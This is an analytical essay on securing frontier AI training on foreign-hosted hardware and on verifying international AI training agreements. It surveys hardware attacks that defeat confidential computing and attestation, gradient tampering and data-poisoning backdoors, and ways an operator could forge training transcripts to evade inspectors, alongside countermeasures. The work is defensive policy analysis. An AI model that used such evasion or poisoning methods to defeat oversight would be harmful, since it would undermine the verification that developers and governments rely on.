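Theft usually ranks above gradient tampering when a model is trained on computers hosted in another country, because it requires only one copy of a saved version of the model, which a host under pressure can hand over in an afternoon. Tampering takes more skill and, for most purposes, access over many training steps. In a company's own cluster, a tight cap on outbound traffic can make tampering the greater threat, but a foreign host can get around such a cap.

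Integrity matters more in three situations. The first is when the developer plans to publish the weights. A thief would then gain only a few months' head start, while a backdoor would reach everyone who downloads the model.

In the second, the host already has comparable models and gains little from another. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) names two models that Emirati organisations have developed, Jais and K2 Think, but a host with its own models may still want a better one. A successful AI industry can even give the host a motive for both attacks, because the host could learn from a foreign rival's model or hold that rival back.

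In the third situation, encryption keeps the weights secret but doesn't guarantee that the machines compute correctly. How likely this is depends on how well confidential computing protects against someone who owns the hardware.

### What confidential computing offers

Confidential computing is meant for this kind of customer. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who controls all the ordinary software on the server and can tap the wires between its chips. The design relies only on the processor and GPU packages being secure, and encrypts everything that travels between them.

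The developer first has to check that the protection is on, and Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes how. The factory builds a secret signing key into each GPU. When a server starts, the hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs the result, producing a report called an attestation. A checking service compares the report with the expected values, and the developer sends the keys that unlock the model and data only if they match.

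A developer can use attestation to check which software a machine loaded, but not whether every result is correct, because a faulty chip can load the right program and still multiply wrongly. Nvidia describes attestation as typically a single check at start-up, so it may not reveal what happens to the machine later in a run of several weeks.

The protection also slows training, though much less than it used to. On four GPUs, Lee and colleagues found that training steps took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019. This was because the GPUs had to encrypt and decrypt the gradients at every stop on the ring, and the training software sent them in many small pieces. Sending fewer, larger pieces cut the slowdown for GPT-2-XL to about threefold.

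Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured far smaller losses on a server with eight newer GPUs:

| Model and number format | Seconds per step, unprotected | Seconds per step, protected | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit | 13.95 | 15.8 | 13% |
| 41 billion weights, 8-bit | 14.5 | 18.0 | 24% |
| About 43 billion weights, mixture of experts | 2.16 | 2.40 | 11% |

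(A mixture of experts uses only some of its weights for each token.) The whole increase came from encrypting traffic between the GPUs. On a $500 million run, an extra 11 to 13 per cent would cost $55 million to $65 million. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential computing company, but they ran each comparison on the same machine and changed only whether the protection was on.

A frontier run needs thousands of such servers, and the tests didn't cover traffic between them, which could be the larger source of overhead. Normally a network card reads and writes GPU memory directly. On the tested system, confidential computing blocks this, so the data has to pass through the server's processor, over an encrypted connection that carries about 10 GB per second for each GPU.

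By a rough estimate, training a trillion-weight model would take nearly twice as long if the GPUs had to wait for data from other servers. Suppose a developer splits the model into 16 pipeline stages of 125 GB each and shards each stage over several servers. In every step, each server collects its stage's weights twice, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass, and exchanges gradients about as large as the weights. That is about 375 GB per server, or 47 GB per GPU, which takes 4.7 seconds at 10 GB per second per GPU. Without that wait, a run of 940,000 steps in 54 days averages about five seconds per step.

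Asad and Grunseid expect a new standard for connecting devices to protected machines to restore the direct route, but the hardware and software for it are not yet available on the system they tested.

### Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

More seriously, the makers of the server processors don't claim to stop an attacker with physical access, which every host has. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack disclosed in October 2025. For less than $1,000, the researchers built a device that observes traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract the secret keys used for attestation from a fully updated Intel machine, and could then forge attestation reports. They also passed Nvidia's check while running the work with no protection.

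In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel maintains that such attacks are outside the scope of its protection. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no fix for the same reason.

A second attack bears more directly on gradient integrity. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that a small device can stop new data from reaching a server's memory, so that the processor reads the old data as if it were current. The encryption doesn't reveal this because the old data still decrypts properly. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the device costs under $200, and the attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access to the machine.

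A host might use this to make a server train on an old batch of text or pass on an old gradient, without being able to read either. That would be the third situation described above, in which the weights stay secret but the results are wrong. De Meulemeester and colleagues didn't test the attack on a training run, and much of training happens in GPU memory, which their device doesn't access. On Intel machines, the same attack can also forge attestation, which puts the weights at risk. SC Media describes the effect on AMD machines as more limited.

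Some attacks don't require opening the server. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a flaw, disclosed in April 2026, that let a malicious host read and change protected memory on AMD servers by controlling how they started up. AMD has issued updates for it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) notes that Nvidia's system is proprietary, very complex and hard to inspect, so outsiders may struggle to find similar flaws in GPUs.

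Attestation can also mislead a developer about which machine it is connected to. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert a connection to a compromised machine after the developer has checked a genuine one (SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026)). The team tested seven ways of tying the check to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

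Chuang and colleagues suggest verifying where a machine is, or accepting only specific processors known to be in safe places. This works for a customer who trusts the data centre and fears an impostor elsewhere. It doesn't help a customer who distrusts the host, because the host's machine is already in the expected location.

Keeping the host's staff away from the machines would help. In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues require two cleared people to be present in protected areas at all times, with a cleared escort for everyone else, including vendors. A developer could apply this rule abroad by renting the space from the host and staffing the server hall itself. The developer would still have to rely on the host country's government not to force its way in.

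Confidential computing still helps when the host is honest but has a dishonest employee who can log in and has no physical access to the hardware. Against a hostile host, it only raises the cost of an attack, and $1,000 is trivial compared with the value of a frontier model.

### What developers are building abroad

The best-known foreign site is Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, a project of OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco, SoftBank and G42. It is the 1-gigawatt first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. Reuters puts its cost at $30 billion and reports that the first 200 megawatts are due in 2026.

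The partners' public descriptions of the project concern serving models to users. When OpenAI announced it in 2025, the company said the site could provide computing capacity within a 2,000-mile radius, which holds up to half the world's population (Capacity Media's *OpenAI to open first international Stargate data centre in UAE*). Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said the project will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. In November 2026 the state oil company ADNOC announced a partnership with G42 and OpenAI to use AI models in planning and running its oil business (UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

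None of these statements mentions frontier training or rules it out. The site will be large enough for it. Asad and Grunseid measured 960 watts per GPU during training without the protection. If servers, networking and cooling bring that to 2 kilowatts, 200 megawatts would run 100,000 GPUs, about as many as in the clusters Meta built for Llama 4.

As long as the site only serves models, gradient tampering there is a hypothetical threat. Theft is a real one, because a server that answers customers needs a complete copy of the weights. The site could also be used for part of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and the developer trains it on the ones that score well. If the developer produced the answers abroad and did the training at home, a host that altered the answers would be poisoning the training data without tampering with gradients.

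The published security conditions are mostly about geopolitics. Reuters reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other technology. Cutting those ties may make it less likely that a stolen model ends up in China, but it doesn't help a developer check whether its computations are correct. G42 told Reuters that it continually reviews the project against the security and resilience standards expected of critical infrastructure, but gave no details.

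Recent events have made availability the more pressing concern. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. Reuters' sources say the Emirati authorities now expect to spread the rest of the campus over several locations and may put some facilities underground. A developer training there would need to keep recent saved versions of its model somewhere else. A full save of a trillion-weight model is 12 TB, so sending one home every 1,000 steps, or about every 80 minutes, would need a steady 20 Gbit/s connection.

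### Three ways to limit the host's power

The simplest remedy is to train at home and use foreign sites only to serve finished models. The host then has no gradients to falsify. It could alter the copy it serves, but that would affect only the customers of that site, and the developer would still have the original. The weights remain exposed unless the developer sends only older or smaller models abroad. The main drawback is that the developer may have less computing power at home. If the largest site there has two thirds of the computing power of the one abroad, a 54-day run takes 81 days.

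A developer that trains abroad can check for tampering by repeating a random 1 per cent of the training steps at home. This costs about $5 million for a $500 million run. The developer needs the same kind of chips in both places, and the foreign site has to send fingerprints of its weights and gradients before the developer chooses which steps to check.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes similar reruns on a separate trusted cluster to show whether a state is keeping to a treaty. It leaves open the problem that the party under inspection might supply code and data designed to fool the check. A developer checking its own run avoids this problem because it wrote the code, chose the data and can keep the originals at home.

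However, checking one step in a hundred means sending 2 TB of weights home about every eight minutes, which takes 32 Gbit/s. To check the optimisation step too, the developer needs the full 12 TB each time, or about 190 Gbit/s. A site that sends this much data can't tightly cap its outbound traffic, so protecting integrity this way removes one of the main defences against theft.

The developer can also split the model so that no foreign site holds all of it, much as Pluralis does with its volunteers. With 16 pipeline stages, for example, machines in the developer's own country could run the first and last, and the foreign site could run the 14 in between. The host could then steal most of the layers but not a working model. This protection is limited, because a capable thief might be able to train replacements for the missing layers at a small fraction of the original cost.

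Splitting also makes gradient tampering a more likely choice for the host, because the middle stages handle no text that it could poison.

The link would have to carry heavy traffic, about 1.6 Tbit/s in each direction with two boundaries between home and abroad and five-second steps. This assumes that each token's intermediate result is 16,000 numbers of 2 bytes, so a batch of 16 million tokens produces 512 GB at each boundary. Thiergart and colleagues also list as an open question whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row.

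| Remedy | Weights | Correctness of training | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train at home, serve abroad | Safe from the host until the finished model goes abroad | Protected from the host | A longer run if home capacity is smaller |
| Repeat 1% of steps at home | Not protected | Exposes tampering that lasts hundreds of steps | $5 million and a link of 32 to 190 Gbit/s |
| Split the model between countries | Partly protected | Not protected | A link of about 1.6 Tbit/s each way |

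For a model whose weights must stay secret, training at home is the only one of the three options that keeps both the weights and the gradients away from a hostile host during the run. A developer that intends to publish its weights can reasonably train abroad and repeat a sample of the steps at home as a check. These checks may also deter a host, because a country that depends on American chips has a lot to lose if the developer finds a false gradient, which it can at least trace to a particular data center.

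## Checking compliance with international agreements on AI training

If two governments agree to limit AI training, each will want proof that the other is complying, and the main suspect is the operator of the cluster. A company guarding against intruders can usually trust most of its own staff, code and logs, but an inspector can't trust those at the cluster, because the operator controls all of them and may have falsified the records. The inspector needs independent evidence that a model's final weights came from the declared data, code and amount of computation.

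An agreement might cap the number of operations in a training run, ban certain data, or require safety tests before training continues. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) assumes that a state may gain from breaking such a rule, but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. Random inspections can deter such a state even if they miss some violations.

### How an inspection would work

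Shavit's design combines records that the chips make automatically with records that the operator keeps:

1. Before training starts, the operator gives the inspector fingerprints of the code, settings and data it plans to use.
2. During training, built-in software on each chip copies the weights in its memory at random moments and stores a fingerprint of each copy where the operator can't change it. If the timing were predictable, the operator could swap in false weights just beforehand.
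3. The inspector examines a random sample of chips for signs of physical tampering and reads the stored fingerprints. The operator has to match each one to a declared training run.
4. The operator loads the full training transcript onto a trusted cluster, a small set of machines that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster confirms that the transcript matches the fingerprints.
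5. The inspector picks segments of the run, each lying between two neighbouring saved versions of the weights. The cluster starts from the earlier version and repeats the training on the declared data.
6. The cluster compares the result with the later saved version and reports whether they match. It can also search the data for anything the agreement forbids.

The operator's secrets stay on the trusted cluster, and the inspector learns little more than the verdict on compliance. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector's side supply and guard the chips, and that the operator's side control everything that leaves the room.

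The result will rarely match exactly, because different machines round numbers differently. Let W₀ be the weights at the start of a segment, W₁ the declared weights at the end, and Ŵ the weights that the trusted cluster gets. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define the error as

‖Ŵ − W₁‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖)

which is the gap between the two results divided by the distance the weights travelled. If the weights moved by about 10 and the results are 0.2 apart, the error is 2 per cent. The same gap would be far more suspicious in a segment where the weights moved by only 0.4.

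The inspector needs to examine only a sample of the chips. Suppose a tenth of a state's chips took part in a forbidden run, and 95 per cent of those stored at least one fingerprint from it. Each inspected chip has a 9.5 per cent chance of exposing the run, so 24 inspections give a 90 per cent chance of catching it. Shavit estimates that finding any run of about 10²⁵ operations among ten million chips worldwide would take roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year, requiring about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Detecting smaller runs would take many more inspections because they use fewer chips.

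### From proving ownership to proving compliance

Researchers first developed these checks to settle disputes over who owned a model. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed "proof-of-learning", in which the owner saves copies of the model throughout training. A thief who had only the final weights would struggle to fake this history, because rerunning a few segments of training would expose the forgery. Researchers later found ways to forge these histories.

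Treaty inspections are even harder because the operator has the true transcript and can use it to build a false one. Shavit also points out that a state might spend more on the forgery than on the original run, whereas proof-of-learning only has to withstand a forger who spends less. Choi and colleagues conclude that a method is reliable only if training on the declared data produces the declared weights, which they call faithfulness, and if it is infeasible to find different data that would produce the same weights, which they call uniqueness.

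Repeating segments tests faithfulness but can't establish uniqueness. Several kinds of forgery take advantage of this, or of the small number of segments an inspector can afford to repeat:

| Forgery | Why it can pass | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing saved versions without training | The inspector repeats only a few segments | A cheap memorisation test on every segment |
| Joining parts of different runs | Only the joins fail to repeat | The same memorisation test |
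| Starting from weights already close to the final ones | The starting weights can still look random | Generating them from an agreed random number |
| Designing or reordering data so that its gradients lead to the desired weights | Every segment repeats correctly | Fixing a random data order before training |
| Hiding finished weights in the data for the code to load | Repeating the code gives the same result | Inspecting the code and requiring a standard structure |

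The memorisation test relies on something Choi and colleagues observed in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Just after a model trains on a text, it predicts that text slightly better than comparable text it has never seen, and the advantage then fades. For a document d and weights W, they define memorisation as

M(d, W) = average error on unseen documents − error on d

The average M for the declared documents should jump in the model version saved right after their segment. If it doesn't, the operator probably didn't train on them in that segment.

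The inspector can also use the size of the jumps to estimate the most declared data the operator could have skipped. Suppose the inspector sets a threshold that only a tenth of unseen documents fall below. Documents the operator skipped would behave like unseen ones, so about a tenth of those would also fall below it. If only 2 per cent of the declared documents fall below the threshold, the operator can have skipped at most about 20 per cent of the declared documents.

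The inspector can run this test on a small sample from every segment. Choi and colleagues estimate that their methods need as little as 1.3 per cent of the computation used in the original run, though inspectors would sometimes need to repeat segments as well. The operator has to fix the random numbers and the order of the data, but otherwise trains as usual.

Choi and colleagues say that their methods are not provably robust, and that any check that uses much less compute than a full rerun of training will almost certainly miss a difference of a few documents. Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor with 250 documents. An operator that left that many out of its declaration would probably pass. The tests are therefore better suited to enforcing a rule against training mainly on forbidden material than to verifying that a model contains no backdoor.

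Fixing the order in advance is also impossible when the model generates its own training data, as in much reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the operator didn't generate this data in a way that would help a forgery, but this check is much less developed than those for ordinary text.

### Why matching segments is not enough

Even a perfect transcript proves only that the declared run took place, and the operator may have done another run that it never declared. Baker and colleagues therefore give the inspector four tasks: confirm that declared work happened as described, confirm that it followed the rules, look for undeclared work on known clusters, and look for hidden clusters. A cheating state will choose whichever violation is hardest to detect, so very accurate reruns do little good if the inspector can't account for the remaining chip time.

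Compute accounting checks for undeclared work on known clusters by comparing the total work the chips did with the work the operator declared. If a state's clusters perform 10²⁷ operations and the accounting is off by just 5 per cent, 5 × 10²⁵ operations remain unexplained. That gap could hide two training runs the size of GPT-4's, which Epoch AI estimates took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Better algorithms also let a developer get more capability from the same number of operations than OpenAI did when it trained GPT-4.

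The error may be larger than 5 per cent. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take about 290 days on 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second but average 40 per cent of that in practice. If the chips actually averaged 42 per cent, they would do 5 per cent more work than declared in that time. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent depending on the task, chips and software. They also cite Meta's observation that the speed of its Llama 3 run varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day.

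An inspector could try to determine the total computation in several ways. One is to assume that the operator uses its chips efficiently and ask why the declared work took as long as it did. Another is to measure the chips' power use and estimate the number of operations from it. The inspector could also compare how power use varies over time with the pattern expected from the declared work, which might reveal a different program running at the same average power.

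A high assumed efficiency leaves less room for hidden work but makes false alarms more likely. If the inspector assumes 45 per cent utilisation and an honest operator with poorly tuned software reaches only 38 per cent, about 16 per cent of its chip time will look unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such operators improve their software, though governments may not want to help a rival train faster.

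An operator can also inflate its declarations, for example by claiming that it ran the same job twice or by adding operations that the program never uses. The declared work would then account for all the chip time, even though a hidden run used part of it. Rerunning samples of the declared work helps expose this, so verifiers need both compute accounting and reruns.

The required accuracy also rises with a state's total computing. If a state performs 10²⁸ operations, the inspector has to account for them to within 0.2 per cent to keep the unexplained number below that estimated for training GPT-4. Baker and colleagues think that external sensors will work best early in an agreement, or wherever a small share of undeclared computing would do little harm.

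### Six layers of verification

Because each method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose six "layers". In principle, a full version of any one of them could carry out all four of the inspector's tasks:

| Layer | Possible evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the code and data a chip used | States may break the security of chips they own |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips or servers | Nobody has a complete method for checking a workload from its traffic |
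| Analog sensors and reruns | Power use, and repeated samples of declared work | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A small, loyal group may keep the secret |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, informants and hacking | Other states can't easily check the findings |

Security features in the chips could give the most detailed records, but their attestation reports are only as reliable as the hardware. Baker and colleagues expect the current and next generation of hardware to be hackable. If inspectors found a flaw that software couldn't fix, replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

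Network taps are best placed to observe gradients directly, because the chips training a model have to exchange them. An inspector could record a random sample of this traffic and compare it with reruns of the training. But a single tap on a connection carrying 100 GB per second would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, and tapping the fastest links between chips would require redesigned hardware. Encryption would also hide the gradients unless the operator shared the keys or turned it off.

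The layers that depend on people need much less new technology. A frontier training run involves many staff who might notice a violation. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. They suggest sending staff on regular visits to an office guarded by the inspectors, so that a state can't identify a whistleblower by watching who goes there. Relying on staff to report violations may become less effective as AI systems take over more of the work and fewer people know what a cluster is doing.

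*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives rough estimates of how soon some verification methods could be ready. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if states gave them access. One design for a secure processor attached to each chip could probably be developed and tested in under two years, and owners could then add it to existing chips. Most of the other methods need years of research. Repeating parts of a training run requires a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They still think states willing to allow more physical access in place of the missing technology could verify many agreements soon.

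Audits of individual companies are at a similarly early stage. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance but judge the top two "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. A treaty inspector would have an even harder task, since a government could order its chip makers, cloud companies and developers to work together to deceive the inspector.

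In at least one relevant pilot, according to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests on protected hardware. Those tests examine how a finished model behaves, not how it was trained. The agreements that Baker and colleagues discuss, like those in Scher and Thiergart, are hypothetical or possible future ones, not treaties in force that require reruns.

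### When a compliant state looks guilty

An inspector who re-runs segments of training must decide how large a difference from the reported result to ignore. A looser tolerance lets a cheat alter the model more without being caught, because small changes in the same direction add up and each re-run starts from a saved version that already contains the earlier ones. With 940 segments and an allowed error of 1 per cent in each, the changes could add up to about nine segments' worth of movement in the model's weights. It is unclear whether that would be enough to teach a model a forbidden skill.

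A stricter tolerance produces more false alarms. If an honest segment has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing and inspectors check 100 segments in each of 50 runs a year, they can expect five false alarms a year. Most should disappear once the trusted cluster repeats the segment a few times, unless its chips consistently round numbers differently from the operator's.

Repeating the segment wouldn't remove a mismatch caused by a third party's tampering. Suppose an intruder on a compliant state's cluster sends false gradients during one segment. The workers average them with the correct ones, and the operator, unaware of the tampering, saves the resulting weights and records their fingerprint. Whenever the trusted cluster repeats the segment from the declared data, it gets weights that differ from the saved ones. The inspector sees the same mismatch as if the state had secretly trained on other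 data.

A rival hoping to discredit a state, or an insider who opposes the agreement, might frame the state by tampering with gradients in its training run so that it fails inspection. This should be much easier than planting a backdoor, because the intruder doesn't have to steer the model or make the change last. The change only has to exceed the inspector's tolerance in a segment that gets checked, and an anonymous tip could direct the inspector to that segment. A faulty chip could also cause a segment to exceed the tolerance by accident.

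However, false gradients may not be the easiest way to frame someone. Shavit treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, so a state that can't produce its transcript would look guilty. An intruder could break a chip's tamper-evident seal or delete the saved versions, as the engineer in Beijing deleted another department's files. Backups at another site protect against deletion but not against false gradients.

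Even rare tampering could make a mismatch hard to interpret. Suppose one run in 100 breaks the rules, and tampering or undetected faults affect one in 100 of the others. If the inspector detects every mismatch, about half of the flagged runs will belong to compliant states.

Records of chip use can help to distinguish a secret training run from gradient tampering. A large undeclared run uses a lot of chip time, while falsifying gradients in an existing run uses hardly any. If a segment of training doesn't match its declared record but all chip time is accounted for, tampering or a fault becomes more likely than a secret extra run. These records don't help to detect violations of a ban on certain data, because training on forbidden text takes as long as training on permitted text.

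A compliant operator can narrow down the cause by recording a fingerprint of every worker's gradient at every step. If it repeats a disputed segment and shows that 24 of its 25 workers computed their gradients correctly throughout, that narrows the problem to one worker and perhaps one machine. This doesn't prove the operator's innocence, because the operator could have fed forbidden data to that worker.

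Baker and colleagues suggest that a cloud company or government is less likely to be complicit in a violation on rented computers if it reports the violation itself. Inspectors could apply the same principle to false gradients. A state that repeats 1 per cent of its own training steps and promptly reports mismatches could point to that record when an inspector finds another mismatch. The state therefore has a reason to check its gradients even if it isn't worried about its model's quality.

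Inspectors can't excuse every state that claims to have been hacked, because guilty states would make the same claim. When findings are unclear, Baker and colleagues propose escalating gradually from questions to a focused investigation and, in extreme cases, to shutting down clusters while the investigation continues. But a shutdown could be what a saboteur wants. For a run that costs $500 million over 54 days, a two-week pause would waste about $130 million of machine time. A less drastic remedy would be to discard the disputed weights and resume from the last saved version that passes inspection. This would take away whatever a cheating state had gained, while a victim would lose some work but could continue without proving who was responsible.

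### Which rules need evidence from inside training

Some agreements wouldn't require inspectors to examine training at all. If a treaty limits only the number of AI chips a state may own, Baker and colleagues note, inspectors need to look for undeclared clusters but not to check what the declared ones are doing. Other rules require more:

| Rule | Evidence that could be enough | Repeat parts of training? |
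|---|---|---|
| Limit on chips owned | Chip registers, factory records and site visits | No |
| Certain chips may not train large models | Physical limits on their connections, and site visits | No |
| No run above a set number of operations | Compute accounting and checks on declared work | Usually |
| No training on forbidden data | A training transcript and checks for undeclared work | Yes |
| Required safety tests on a finished model | Tests, and proof that the operator uses the same weights | No |

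Scher and Thiergart are particularly hopeful about physical limits on the connections between groups of chips. Inspectors might allow 128 chips to communicate quickly within a group but give the group only a slow connection to the outside, enough to send text to users but not to exchange gradients with other groups. If each chip ran at 40 per cent of a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the group could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, less than a tenth of the estimate for training GPT-4. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the code, weights or gradients.

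The connection would have to be too slow even for training methods that compress gradients or exchange them rarely. The participants who trained Covenant-72B, for instance, shared compressed updates only once every 30 steps.

The best argument for inspecting the training run itself is that chips, buildings and power readings look much the same whatever a cluster is learning. Counting chips cannot show, for example, whether a model trained on a banned collection of biological data. Checking compliance with a rule about the content of training therefore requires a transcript of the run, and inspectors have to repeat parts of the run to trust that transcript. They would mostly compare saved weights rather than individual gradients. Gradient records are useful when a violation may involve only a few steps, when someone needs to locate the source of a mismatch, or when inspectors suspect that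 the data was designed to push the weights towards a chosen result.

Simple limits are easier to check, and checking them reveals less about a state's models. Shavit warns that very strict verification may make states less likely to comply, and says they would accept a 1 per cent overhead much more readily than a 20 per cent one. For a limit on chips, it is sensible to start by counting them and encouraging whistleblowers, and gradient checks would add little. Chip counts and whistleblowing can both miss violations, because smuggled chips won't appear in a register and a small group of vetted staff may keep a secret.

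Limits on chips or operations also weaken over time, because better algorithms let a state train a more capable model within the same limits. Governments would have to keep lowering the limits or add rules about what models learn. They would need to start developing trusted clusters and reliable reruns well before such rules took effect.
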